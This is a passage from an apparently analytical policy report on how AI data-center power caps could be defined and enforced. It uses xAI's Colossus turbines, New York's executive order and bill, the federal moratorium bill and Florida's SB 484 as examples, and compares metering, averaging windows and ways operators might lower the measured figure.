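| July 2026 | 300.5 MW | 1,201 MW | 4.0 |

The ratio falls whenever TVA approves more supply and rises whenever xAI adds turbines and chips, so a regulator could not correct for the missing power with a fixed multiplier.

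A grid-based cap could soon have the opposite problem and overstate the site's growth. On 29 November 2026 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that a new 500-kilovolt link to TVA's grid would bring Colossus 2 almost 1 GW of additional power. Voltgrid News found no confirmation from TVA. xAI has agreed with Mississippi to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. If the link only replaced turbines, the site's connection capacity would rise by almost 1 GW with no added chips.

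The link will probably support growth as well. Epoch projects 1,531 MW of IT load in early 2027, which implies total site power of 1,837–2,297 MW. Mississippi has approved 41 permanent turbines rated at about 1,240 MW in total, and the link would bring the site's supply to about 2,240 MW.

#### Generators across a state line

A cap that counts the grid connection plus "on-site" generation would, read literally, leave out the Southaven turbines, which are on a different property in a different state. SemiAnalysis notes that the local chamber of commerce had said in May 2025 that no turbines would be in Memphis, which was true. A cap has to count any generator that can supply the data center by a private line, wherever it is, and give some authority the right to inspect both ends of the line. The local utility, MLGW, cannot do these inspections, since it states that it has "no role" in xAI's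 use of turbines.

#### Why a company would pay for its own power

Cleanview reports that mobile generators let xAI open its first data center in four months, while a grid connection could take more than five years in some American markets. According to Gaffney, the firm estimates that an AI data center can earn $10–12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 100 MW site three years early would add $3.0–3.6 billion in revenue.

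The turbines cost little compared with what customers pay for the computing. According to Cleanview, SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. A month later, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the two Colossus sites. Companies therefore already have a strong reason to generate their own power, and a cap on grid connections would give them another. It would also push them toward gas turbines, which bring the noise and pollution that residents of Southaven are fighting.

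### Why adding up generator nameplates overshoots

In July 2026 the Southaven turbines had a combined nameplate rating of 1,775 MW, nearly twice the estimated IT load. Cooling and losses explain part of the difference, but the whole site needed only an estimated 1,135–1,419 MW. The surplus nameplate capacity was therefore 356–640 MW, equivalent to between 14 and 25 of the site's average-sized turbines.

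A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines because it has no utility power to use when one fails or is down for maintenance. Manufacturers usually rate gas turbines at 15 °C, and turbines produce less in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power. An operator in Mississippi whose turbines had a rated capacity exactly equal to the site's draw would run short of power in July.

Replacing equipment inflates the total further. xAI is removing its temporary turbines as it brings the permanent ones online. If it had all the permanent turbines on site before removing the last temporary ones, the combined nameplate capacity would be about 3,015 MW, more than twice the estimated draw of the whole site.

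Batteries are harder still to count, because they store energy from the turbines or the grid and generate none themselves. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* describes a satellite image showing 720 Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries. Cleanview's figures for Colossus 1 imply about 1.9 MW per Megapack in 2025 and about 1.0 MW in 2026. The two ratings probably reflect different discharge times, since a battery that empties in two hours has twice the power rating of one that stores the same energy and empties in four. At those ratings, the 720 units would add either 1,390 MW or 730 MW to the site's nameplate total.

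Adding on-site generation to grid connection capacity would be unfair to ordinary data centers with backup generators. A small site that peaks at 30 MW might have a 40 MW grid connection and 40 MW of diesel generators. The generators run only when the grid fails, but the two capacities add up to 80 MW, so the site would exceed a 75 MW cap.

### Counting every source, without the spares

One fix is to cap the maximum sustained power that all sources together can deliver to the site, excluding spare units. The inspector adds only sources that can run at the same time. In the small site above, a transfer switch connects the halls to either the grid or the diesel generators, never both, so the site counts as 40 MW. If the operator rewired the generators to run alongside the grid, the site would count as 80 MW. Batteries count as zero because they cannot sustain the load for more than a few hours.

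The rule then has to specify how many generators count as spare. If the operator decides, it can call half the fleet spare and still run all of it. A fixed allowance, such as the two largest machines, is harder to abuse. The permanent Southaven plant will have 41 turbines, the largest rated at 50 MW each. Excluding two of the largest would leave about 1,140 MW, and a 1,000 MW grid link would bring the total to 2,140 MW. With overhead of 20–50%, that could support 1,430–1,780 MW of computing, a range that includes Epoch's projection of 1,531 MW.

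The fixed allowance works less well for the temporary fleet. Leaving out its two largest machines would remove perhaps 100 MW of the 1,775 MW, far less than the actual surplus. The lines to Memphis may set a lower limit, since the halls can receive no more power than the cables and transformers can carry. An inspector with the wiring diagrams could use the lower of the net generating capacity and the line capacity.

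#### What the inspector needs

This method requires the inspector to have a current list of generators, their nameplate ratings and the wiring diagrams. Such a list can go out of date quickly, as it did in Southaven. Environmental groups believed there were 33 turbines when they sued in April 2026. Cleanview reports that the regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview itself counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Gaffney reports that the July count of 69 was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged.

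Air permits would not have provided the list of turbines. Mississippi had exempted the trailer-mounted turbines from permits for up to a year, so in mid-May about 1,300 MW of temporary turbines had no permit. The state had approved 1,240 MW of permanent turbines, but none was in place. On 30 October a federal judge held that the trailer-mounted turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. A power cap should avoid this dispute by counting any machine that can supply the halls, whether or not it is mounted on a trailer.

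Much of the turbine counting can be done from outside the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that the group tracks sites through satellite images and permits. This is an advantage for a treaty, because a country could check another's turbines without entering the site. The images would have to be frequent, since 19 turbines totaling about 500 MW arrived at Southaven in less than six weeks.

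### Metering at the entrance to the data hall

The other fix is to meter power where it enters the data halls. All the power the computers use passes this point, whether it comes from TVA, a turbine in Mississippi or a battery, and a spare generator adds nothing to the reading until it runs. The inspector therefore no longer needs to know which generators are backups.

The inspector must work inside the building, finding every cable into the halls, sealing a meter on each and checking that nobody has added a cable or put a generator behind a meter. If Colossus 2 had the same layout as Meta's site, with about 2.5 MW of computing per main switchboard, it would need almost 380 meters. Metering the high-capacity lines where they enter each building would take far fewer meters, but the readings would include cooling equipment fed from the same lines. A company that trains AI models may also object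 to giving a foreign government detailed power readings, because the readings could show when training runs start and stop.

Gas deliveries provide a rough independent check on the meters. Suppose the hall and cooling meters at an off-grid site show an average of 900 MW over a 30-day month, or 648,000 MWh. If the turbines burn 2.5 MWh of gas for each megawatt-hour of electricity, the gas company should have delivered 1.62 million MWh. Deliveries of 2 million MWh would imply 152,000 MWh of unmetered electricity, an average of about 210 MW. But less efficient turbines, which need 3 MWh of gas per megawatt-hour, would explain nearly all of the difference, so the check would expose only a large hidden hall.

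An inspector also cannot learn from a meter how much more the site could run tomorrow. An agreement could sensibly require both metering and a count of supply, since a site with far more supply than metered use could grow fastest without anyone noticing.

### Connections whose limit changes by the hour

The limit on Colossus 1's grid power depends on demand across the grid. TVA's chief executive told Louisville Public Media (2024) that TVA approved the first 150 MW on the condition that xAI could cut its demand within 30 minutes of a request. MLGW confirmed in 2025 that it, TVA and xAI had signed an agreement requiring xAI to reduce its grid use when demand is high. An unnamed source told Hardiman, in *TVA board to vote on powering xAI*, that the company planned to stop drawing grid power entirely if necessary. This arrangement, which engineers call a flexible connection, lets the utility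 connect a large customer sooner because it doesn't have to guarantee the full amount of power at the busiest hours.

The second 150 MW is firm, so TVA undertakes to supply it even when the grid is under strain. If the first 150 MW is still fully interruptible, Colossus 1 may draw 300 MW at most times but only 150 MW during periods of strain. A 200 MW cap would therefore bind if it counted the full 300 MW, but not if it counted only the firm 150 MW.

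A cap on grid connection capacity should use the highest limit in any hour, because reducing the grid supply need not reduce computing at a site with other sources of power. Colossus 1 could still meet its estimated total draw of 310 MW with 150 MW from the grid and 198 MW from its 12 turbines, without using its batteries. Averaging the limit over the year would change little, since 100 hours at 150 MW would lower the average only from 300 to 298 MW.

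### The wider move to on-site power

Other companies have followed xAI's example, according to Cleanview, and suppliers are building businesses to supply them. Solaris Energy Infrastructure has committed about 1,140 MW of rental turbines to xAI, or 67% of its order book, which implies about 560 MW for other customers. SpaceX has ordered five much larger gas turbines with a total rating of 1,900 MW, more than the whole temporary fleet at Southaven.

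A national or global cap that relied on grid connections would already miss a noticeable amount of capacity. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch covers have a combined 15.7 GW of IT capacity, and Colossus 2 accounts for about 6% of that. According to Nashville Scene, US Energy Department data put data centers in Memphis's county at 1,000 MW or more, while MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to the two Colossus sites at about the same time.

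American policy now encourages technology companies to secure their own power. In March 2026 a group of them signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need. TVA has since also signed, and describes the pledge as a way to make large users pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure so that households do not.

The pledge specifies who pays for the power but not how it reaches the data center. A company can keep the pledge by paying for a new power plant that feeds the public grid, then powering its data center through an ordinary grid connection. It can also put turbines beside the data center, as xAI did. Both data centers could run the same number of chips, but a cap on connection capacity would count the first in full and might not count the second at all.

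## Power a site could draw: New York's order and the federal moratorium bill

A cap on potential draw, meaning the most power a site could use from any source, would have covered Colossus 2 even when its grid supply was only 0.5 MW. New York's governor adopted this kind of test in July 2026, whereas the state legislature chose peak demand. A bill in the U.S. Senate uses potential draw in part of its definition.

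### New York's order and the legislature's bill

Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It pauses discretionary permits from New York's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) for building or expanding data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, as quoted by the law firm Linklaters. According to *New York State E.O. 62*, in the newsletter ISOC LIVE, the order treats facilities on the same site or on contiguous sites as one data center. It excludes those used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Local permitting continues, so a 60 MW project that needs no discretionary DEC permit may escape the pause, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes.

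The words "can consume" decide which sites the order covers, because any site that does consume 50 MW also can. Several summaries of the order changed or dropped those words. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* refers to data centers that "consume" 50 MW. Kelles writes "projected electric demand" in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, and the law firm Cuddy & Feder describes covered sites as typically needing 50,000 kW of "continuous electricity". Foley & Lardner, another law firm, comes closest to the order's wording with "capable of using".

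The choice of words matters for a site half the size of the reference site, with a 60 MW connection, a 50 MW contract, a metered peak of 35 MW and an average of 30 MW. It is under the threshold if the test is what the site consumes or needs continuously, but probably over if the test is what it is capable of using.

The legislature's bill, A11560, would stop DEC from issuing new permits to large data centers for one year. It passed both houses on 4 June, 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Hochul had still not signed it on 2 December, when Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that it was on its way to the governor's desk.

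The New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), the text of A11560, defines a large data center as one with "a peak demand of twenty megawatts or more". It does not define peak demand or specify the interval for measuring it. A data center that has not opened has no peak demand, so DEC would have to use a forecast, and a New York State Assembly summary (2026) describes the test as "projected peak electric demand". The forecast would presumably come from the developer, who benefits from a low one.

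The bill also sets the threshold for renewable energy duties at a "peak load" of 5 MW but the threshold for labor standards at a "peak demand capacity" of 5 MW. A developer's lawyer could argue that the legislature added "capacity" on purpose, and that the labor standards therefore depend on potential draw while the moratorium depends on actual draw. An earlier New York State Senate bill, S9144, avoided this ambiguity by covering sites "capable of using twenty megawatts of electricity or more".

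A11560 also sets its threshold for a data center at 1 MW of peak demand used for computing and related services, but uses total peak demand to decide whether a data center is large. Under a literal reading, a private hospital campus that peaks at 20 MW, of which 1 MW runs servers, could be a large data center. In *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, the Business Council of New York State opposes the bill partly because the definition would reach further than intended.

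A11560 handles on-site generation better than a cap on connections does. A data center qualifies if it receives electricity, gas or water from a utility, so a site that generated all its own power from utility gas would still count.

### Projects between 20 and 50 MW

Kelles, who cosponsored A11560, argues that sites below 50 MW can still have significant effects. The grid's interconnection queue gives an upper limit on the requested power that the lower threshold would add, but not on the number of projects.

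In June 2026 the queue contained 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 MW, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The average is 346 MW, far above either threshold. If ten of the 28 were between 20 and 50 MW, they would account for at most 500 MW, or 5% of the total, and the other 18 would average at least 510 MW. Even if 27 were just below 50 MW and one project made up the rest, the 27 would account for only 14%.

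The order cites a larger total, nearly 12 GW of data center requests in May 2026. Factories may account for some of the difference, since NYISO MMU (2026), the market monitor for the state's grid operator, counted just over 12 GW of large loads of every kind in March. The queue may also omit small projects that connect to a utility's lower-voltage lines without a study by the grid operator. These projects are the most likely to fall between the thresholds, so the share of projects in that range could be much higher than the share of power.

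Much of the queue will not be built soon, if ever. NYISO, the grid operator, had 29 large projects totaling 6,055 MW in its queue in July 2025 and expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of that demand by 2035.

The gap between 20 and 50 MW is also smaller than it looks if the bill counts peak demand and the order counts capacity. The Texas data centers in ERCOT's sample peaked at 49.8% of their approved capacity. At that ratio, A11560's 20 MW threshold would equal about 40 MW of capacity, compared with 50 MW for the order. If a site's peak is less than 40% of its capacity, the order can be stricter. A half-empty data center that could draw 50 MW but peaks at 18 MW would be over the order's threshold and under the bill's, unless DEC used a forecast for the full building.

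### The federal bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centers. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June.

Under the Senate text, a site of any size is an AI data center if it is "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". Any other site must have a "maximum rated power capacity or total peak power load" above 20 MW to qualify. It must also either be able to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or have cooling that brings liquid to individual components or submerges the hardware.

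The bill could therefore cover a 5 MW site that serves a popular chatbot, because of its use alone, but would exempt a 30 MW site that stores files on air-cooled, low-power racks. Both cases make it inaccurate to call the bill a moratorium above 20 MW. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, gives no threshold and describes a ban on "the construction of new data centers", which overstates the scope of the Senate definition.

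#### AI "at scale"

The bill does not define "at scale". Training a leading model on 100,000 chips surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether a hospital group running a small model for its own doctors does. The test is hard to apply to a rented data center, because the landlord may not know what tenants use their chips for. It is also written in the present tense, so read literally, this part of the definition would miss buildings that have not opened yet. A court would probably include intended use, because new buildings are the bill's main target. New York's S9144 was clearer because it used the phrase "designed or intended".

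A test based on use has the advantage of having no megawatt threshold. A company that split its AI computing among many 15 MW sites would avoid the 20 MW test but would still be covered by this one.

#### Rated capacity or peak load

To be covered, a site needs to exceed 20 MW on only one of the two power measures, rated power capacity or total peak load. Suppose a site has halls rated at 18 MW of computing and a PUE of 1.25. If "rated power capacity" means the rated IT load, the site is below the threshold on that measure, but it is still covered because its total peak load could reach 22.5 MW. Conversely, a site rated at 25 MW is covered even if it has never drawn more than 15 MW. Using both measures reduces the need to decide what "rated" refers to, but if a site draws 15 MW through a 25 MW transformer into halls rated at 18 MW, its operator could still dispute which rating counts.

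#### Power per rack

The rack test is a way to identify AI computing without knowing what the software does, because racks of AI chips need far more power than most others. Meta budgets 49.2 kW for a GB200 rack, more than twice the bill's figure. An inspector can check the circuits and cooling pipes on a building's plans before any servers are installed, so this test suits new construction better than the test based on use.

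Older AI servers are easier to keep below the per-rack threshold. An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, so two in one rack come to 20.4 kW. An operator could wire every rack for 15 kW and install one air-cooled server in each. For 100,000 chips, this would take 12,500 racks, more floor space and longer network cables. This layout would probably not help such a large operator, whose site would still count as AI at scale, but it could help one whose use of AI was small or hard to prove.

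Duplicate power feeds make the bill's 20 kW threshold harder to apply. A rack may have two 12 kW feeds, with the operator keeping its load below 12 kW so that either feed can carry it alone. Together, the feeds could deliver 24 kW. The bill covers sites "designed or equipped" to deliver 20 kW, and this rack is arguably equipped for 24 kW even though its designers planned for 12 kW.

The test also has no minimum number of racks. A bank's 30 MW data center with one 20 kW rack could be covered, as could a 30 MW cryptocurrency mine that submerges its machines in liquid and runs no AI. A drafter could require high-power racks to make up at least, say, a tenth of the site's rated IT load.

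#### The three definitions applied to the same sites

In this table, each site's peak equals its potential draw unless the first column gives both.

| Site | Executive Order 62 | A11560 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 MW, serves a popular chatbot | No | No | Probably, by use |
| 30 MW, file storage, air-cooled 10 kW racks | No | Yes | No |
| 30 MW, cryptocurrency mine with submerged machines | No | Probably | Yes |
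| Could draw 60 MW, peaks at 35 MW, GB200 racks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could draw 60 MW, peaks at 18 MW, GB200 racks | Yes | No, on its actual peak | Yes |

The aggregation rules differ too. The federal bill combines connected or adjacent sites under common control, and A11560 combines commonly controlled facilities "at the same site". The order, as ISOC LIVE summarizes it, has no ownership condition, so two unrelated companies with 30 MW each on neighboring plots could count as one 60 MW data center. The same wording would catch a developer that split a campus among affiliates whose common owner was hard to trace, though it seems harsh on unrelated neighbors.

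### Which component sets the limit

The component with the lowest limit determines how much power a site can draw. The table gives the limits for the half-size version of the reference site. Figures for computing equipment are multiplied by the site's PUE of 1.25 to include cooling and losses.

| Limit | Whole-site power | What it takes to go higher | 50 MW or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 60 MW | New lines or transformers | Yes |
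| Utility contract | 50 MW | A new agreement | Yes |
| Power and cooling for the halls | 50 MW | More electrical and cooling equipment | Yes |
| Servers in place, at nameplate | 45 MW | More servers | No |
| Metered peak | 35 MW | More work for the same servers | No |

On a strict reading, this site can consume 45 MW today, because it lacks the servers to use more. It could consume 50 MW once the operator fills the remaining racks, and 60 MW with a larger contract and more cooling. "Can consume" therefore needs a time limit as well as a number of megawatts. A rule might count the most power the site could draw within a year without a new permit or transformer. That would include power for added servers, so the figure would be at least 50 MW.

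Backup generators would not raise this figure, because a second source of power does not increase how much the same servers and chillers can use. They do inflate the total when a regulator adds up supply.

#### Breaker settings and permit conditions

A circuit breaker disconnects equipment when the current exceeds a set level, and technicians can adjust that level on many large breakers. Suppose a site's equipment could draw 60 MW, but the operator sets the main breaker to trip at 45 MW. If that setting counts as the site's limit, the site falls under the order's threshold, but the operator could raise the setting back above the threshold in an afternoon. If the setting doesn't count, an operator willing to accept a lower limit has to replace working equipment to prove it.

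If a permit limits a site's power draw, "can" could mean either physically able or legally allowed. American air pollution rules use a similar concept, "potential to emit", which is a plant's maximum capacity to emit after accounting for enforceable limits on how it operates. DEC could likewise exclude a site whose permit forbids it to draw more than 45 MW. None of the published summaries of the order mentions such a rule.

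An enforceable condition is probably enough if the cap is meant to protect the grid or the air, since a site that obeys it does no more harm than a smaller one. It is less protective if the cap is meant to limit AI computing. A site that went from 45 to 60 MW could power about 6,700 more GB200 chips, assuming a PUE of 1.25 and 1,800 watts per chip, and the developer might finish a training run before the regulator could impose a penalty. A relay that the utility owns and seals would be better, because the operator could not raise the limit without breaking the seal or getting the utility's help.

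#### Building in phases

A developer might open a 40 MW hall first and add 20 MW two years later. If the first transformers can carry 60 MW, DEC could say the site can consume 60 MW from the start. If the developer only leaves space for another transformer, the first phase looks like a 40 MW data center. The order applies to expansions, so DEC could still put the second phase on hold, but the first hall would already be running.

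A11560 is easier to get around in this way because it exempts modifications of existing permits. A developer could get new permits for a 19 MW first phase, which would not count as a large data center, and then ask DEC to modify them for a 60 MW site. The bill also exempts large data centers that start construction by its effective date, without limiting how much they may add afterward. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) notes that the order has no such exemption and that its coverage depends instead on whether DEC had found the application complete before the order's date.

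The bill's requirement to fund community programs has a similar gap. It applies to an existing large data center that adds at least 20 MW in a "major expansion", so a 60 MW site could grow to 117 MW in three steps of 19 MW without triggering it. Counting the full planned size at the first permit and adding up all later expansions would close both gaps.

### Spare capacity and sites that never use it

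A test of potential draw counts spare capacity, so it covers growth before a meter records it, as a cap on contracted power does. At the half-size site, the test would count the 15 MW the operator could add by filling its racks and running them harder.

The same property makes the test unfair to some operators. A site may have spare capacity because its tenants never arrived, or because a bank keeps it in reserve for a failure that may never occur. Like a cap on UPS nameplates, the test could also lead operators to install less spare equipment.

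A sealed limit would reduce this problem. An operator that will never draw more than 45 MW loses little by letting its utility enforce that limit, and could then be exempt from a 50 MW cap. An operator that refuses may only need extra power on hot afternoons, but it may also be planning to add servers, so the regulator would have good reason to keep counting its full capacity.

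## Metered power: Florida's 15-minute peak and limits on yearly averages

A meter records the power a site draws, so spare transformers, empty halls and unused contracts add nothing to the total. The total does depend on the averaging period, where the meter sits, and which meters a law adds together. Florida adopted a 15-minute peak in 2026, while Germany has a threshold based on yearly energy. A cap on yearly energy would allow much larger bursts of computing than a cap on the 15-minute peak.

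### Florida's 50 MW peak

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to data centers* (2026), usually called SB 484, sets rules on electricity rates and water permits for large users. The governor approved it on 7 May 2026 (Florida Senate, 2026). It covers customers with "an anticipated monthly peak load of 50 megawatts or more" at a single location, and defines the peak as the highest average load over a 15-minute interval. A rival House bill would have covered sites requiring at least "25 megawatts of energy resources" (quoted in Holland & Knight, 2026). The enacted test is clearer, because "energy resources" could have meant grid supply, generators or batteries.

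Because the peak is "anticipated", the law relies on a forecast of a meter reading. It does not specify who makes the forecast, or whether it covers the first year or the finished site. It also has no clause for a customer that forecasts 45 MW and later draws 55 MW. The utilities' rate rules could fill this gap. FSU College of Law's *Who Pays for the Grid?* notes that utilities had to file them with the state's regulator by 1 October 2026.

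The word "monthly" is also somewhat unclear. A site that peaks at 52 MW in August and 44 MW in every other month probably qualifies, because one month is enough on an ordinary reading, but its operator could argue that the law means a typical month.

#### Tenants and locations

The law counts tenants in a colocation building together. If four tenants with 15 MW each share a site, the law applies because their total is 60 MW, although none of them is near 50 MW alone. Sites at separate locations are counted separately even if they have the same owner, so a company could have four 49 MW sites around the state, 196 MW in total, without the law applying to any of them. The law does not define "single location", and the FSU College of Law says the rule may matter to developers whose projects have several entities, buildings, parcels or phases.

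For some companies, the 50 MW line is already a power cap. Utilities are barred from knowingly serving a customer of 50 MW or more if it is a "foreign entity", which includes companies based in a "foreign country of concern" and their subsidiaries. Such a company could buy power for a 49 MW data center but not for a 50 MW one. Renting might avoid this limit, because the utility's customer is then usually the landlord. However, the definition of a large customer also "includes" entities with colocation agreements at a qualifying site, so even a 2 MW foreign tenant in a 60 MW building could arguably count as one.

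The water rules apply to a single location that has a data center "on site" and a peak of 50 MW or more. Under a literal reading, a steel mill that peaks at 60 MW and has a small, separately cooled server room would be a "large-scale data center" and could not get a water permit without a hearing.

#### The ban on splitting

A customer may not split its load at one location into several smaller connections to avoid the large-customer rules. For example, an operator cannot take 60 MW through two 30 MW connections and claim that each is below the threshold.

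The ban has three limits a drafter would want to fix. It is in the electricity rules but not the water rules, though those count the whole location anyway. It depends on the customer's purpose, and an operator can usually find an engineering reason for a second connection. It also applies to "a customer", so two neighboring affiliates that each take 30 MW could claim to be two customers. The colocation clause might still apply to them if they had an agreement to share the site.

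To identify foreign entities, Florida's law presumes that anyone with at least 25% of a company's voting interests or profits controls it. A cap could use the same presumption to combine customers under common control, but Florida does not use it for that purpose.

### The 100 MW tax test

Florida uses another definition for its sales-tax exemption for data center equipment and electricity. A site qualifies only if its "critical IT load" is at least 100 MW, up from 15 MW before a 2025 change, according to a Florida Senate summary. The definition, quoted in EY (2025), covers power capacity reserved solely for owners or tenants to run their servers and excludes cooling and lighting. This is close to the rated IT load.

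The reference site has a rated IT load of 80 MW and a metered peak of 70 MW. The table applies both tests to that site and to others, most of which have the same proportions.

| Site | Rated IT load | Anticipated peak | SB 484 applies? | Large enough for tax exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller site | 50 MW | 44 MW | No | No |
| Reference site | 80 MW | 70 MW | Yes | No |
| Larger site | 120 MW | 105 MW | Yes | Yes |
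| Larger site with only a third of its load expected | 120 MW | 35 MW | No | Yes |

With these proportions, sites with a rated IT load from about 57 MW to just under 100 MW are subject to SB 484 but too small for the exemption. Sites that qualify for the exemption but are not subject to SB 484 are rarer. At a PUE of 1.25, a site with exactly 100 MW of rated IT load stays below a 50 MW peak only if its computers never draw more than 40% of their rated load. This could easily be true of a new building, and its operator could properly report 100 MW to the tax authorities and a peak below 50 MW to the utility.

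The tax rules have stronger checks. The Florida Department of Revenue's *FAC 12A 1.108 Exemption for Data Center Property* requires an independent licensed engineer to certify the load. The owner must certify it again at each five-year review, and Greenberg Traurig warns that back taxes, penalties and interest can be due on a site that has lost its eligibility. An engineer can certify capacity from the building's design and equipment, but a forecast peak also depends on how many tenants arrive and what they run.

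### How the averaging window changes a cap

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 has a threshold based on energy use instead of peak power. A company needs an energy or environmental management system if it uses more than 7.5 gigawatt-hours (GWh, thousands of megawatt-hours) a year, averaged over the last three calendar years. That equals an average draw of about 0.86 MW (7,500 MWh divided by 8,760 hours). The act counts fuel as well as electricity and adds up use across all the company's sites, a very different approach to aggregation from Florida's.

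The three-year average can hide a large increase. A company that uses 2 GWh in each of two years and 18 GWh in the third averages 7.3 GWh and stays below the threshold, even though it averaged more than 2 MW in the third year. This delay does little harm when crossing the threshold only means that the company needs a management system.

A cap on computing would suffer more. Suppose a site runs at 200 MW for six months and shuts down for the other six.

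200 MW × 4,380 hours = 876,000 MWh

876,000 MWh ÷ 8,760 hours = 100 MW

The site complies with a 100 MW cap on its yearly average, although it draws 200 MW whenever it runs. To comply, the operator has to switch the servers off for the rest of the year. If they idled at 20% of full power instead, the average would be 120 MW, and the site could run at full power for only about four and a half months a year to stay within the cap.

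Averaging over calendar years makes this worse. If the site shuts down from January to June, runs at 200 MW from July through the following June, and then shuts down again, it averages about 100 MW in each calendar year, even though it ran at double the cap for twelve months straight. A rolling window prevents this by applying the limit to every 365-day period, whenever it starts.

The next table gives the longest a site could run above a 100 MW cap within a rolling averaging window if it draws nothing for the rest of the window. This time equals the window's length multiplied by the cap and divided by the power the site draws while running.

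| Averaging window | At 200 MW | At 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 3 days |
| 365 days | 182.5 days | 36.5 days |

#### What this means for training runs

At a PUE of 1.25 and about 1,800 watts of IT power per GB200 chip, a 1,000 MW site can run roughly 440,000 chips. Under a 100 MW limit on yearly average power, those chips could train a model for five weeks, using as much energy and doing about as much computing as 44,000 chips running all year. A yearly average therefore limits how much computing a site does in a year but barely limits how fast the site can do it. If the site reports once a year, the regulator might not learn of the run until months after the model was finished.

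A 15-minute peak has the opposite weakness of limiting speed but not duration, so a company could keep a 100 MW run going for two years. This matters less than it seems, because a developer that takes two years to train a model will probably release it after its competitors have moved on.

Running in bursts is expensive, which partly deters operators from using it to get around a yearly cap. To run at 200 MW for half the year, an operator has to buy twice as many chips as it would to run at 100 MW all year. Leaving them idle for the other half forgoes $1.0–1.2 billion, at Cleanview's estimate of $10–12 million in yearly revenue per megawatt. Most cloud companies would rather run a smaller site continuously. An AI developer racing to finish one model might well pay, and such a cap is mainly meant to limit that kind of developer.

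A short averaging window is better than a yearly one for limiting large training runs. Fifteen minutes may be stricter than necessary, since a brief equipment test could put a site in breach. A rolling 30-day average would allow the test and still limit a 1,000 MW site to three days at full power in any 30. A drafter could combine that average with a somewhat higher limit on the 15-minute peak, so that nobody gains by building a site ten times the permitted size.

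### Lowering the reading without less computing

#### Batteries

A battery can cut a site's metered peak by supplying part of the load when demand is highest and recharging when it is lower. For example, a site might need 60 MW for two hours on a hot afternoon and 44 MW for the rest of the day. A battery that delivers 12 MW for those two hours supplies 24 MWh and cuts the metered load to 48 MW. If 15% of the energy is lost, recharging takes about 28 MWh, which adds 2.8 MW for ten hours at night and brings the metered load to 46.8 MW. The metered load therefore stays below 50 MW all day.

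SB 484 does not make clear whether this site's "load" is 60 MW or 48 MW. The lower number is reasonable for a law about grid costs, because the utility has to supply less power, but it would be a mistake to use it in a cap on computing.

Batteries cannot push the peak below the average, however, because they have to recharge. The reference site could lower its 70 MW peak only to slightly over 60 MW. Under a 50 MW limit, a site with a load factor of 86% could use batteries to hide a true peak of about 58 MW, and one at 80% could hide about 62 MW. During a long training run at steady power, batteries could hide even less. A battery does not help at all under a cap on average power, and its losses slightly raise the site's total consumption.

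#### Work at other sites

An operator can also divide computing among sites, as Florida's rule would allow the company with four 49 MW sites to do. Chatbot requests are easy to divide because each one can go to a different building. Training one model across several sites is harder because the chips must keep exchanging results over long distances. A cap on each site therefore restricts training more than answering chatbot requests, but only to the extent that distance slows training.

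If the cap applied to each site's 30-day average, a company could alternate between two sites. With a limit of 50 MW, it could run 100 MW at the first for 15 days, copy the partly trained model to the second, and run 100 MW there for the next 15. Each site would average 50 MW, and the run would continue at 100 MW all month. The company would need twice as many chips, but the whole run would be in one building at a time.

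A company-wide cap would stop both methods if the regulator added the sites together. The regulator would then have to choose, as in the Texas figures, between adding each site's own peak and using the highest combined draw at any one moment. The combined figure is fairer to a company that moves the same work back and forth between sites, but the regulator can calculate it only if both meters record the same intervals.

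#### Generators behind the meter

If a data center needs 200 MW and gets 160 MW from its own turbines, the utility's meter reads 40 MW. Grid companies call this netting. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, let customers net unlimited load when it calculated transmission charges. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, has since accepted a 50 MW threshold that excludes on-site backup power, according to the National Law Review.

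To enforce a cap, the regulator should meter each generator's output and add it to the utility's reading for the same interval. In the example, 40 MW from the grid and 160 MW from the turbines add up to 200 MW. Batteries need metering in both directions so the regulator can subtract the power that charges them and add the power they deliver.

#### Meter intervals and tampering

Many meters divide the day into fixed intervals, such as 12:00 to 12:15. A site that normally draws 38 MW could draw 60 MW from 12:07:30 to 12:22:30. Each fixed interval would contain half the burst and average 49 MW, while a meter with a rolling window would record 60 MW. SB 484 refers to "a 15-minute interval" without specifying which kind. Splitting a burst across two intervals is of little use for a training run that lasts weeks, but a cap should still require a rolling window, since it costs almost nothing.

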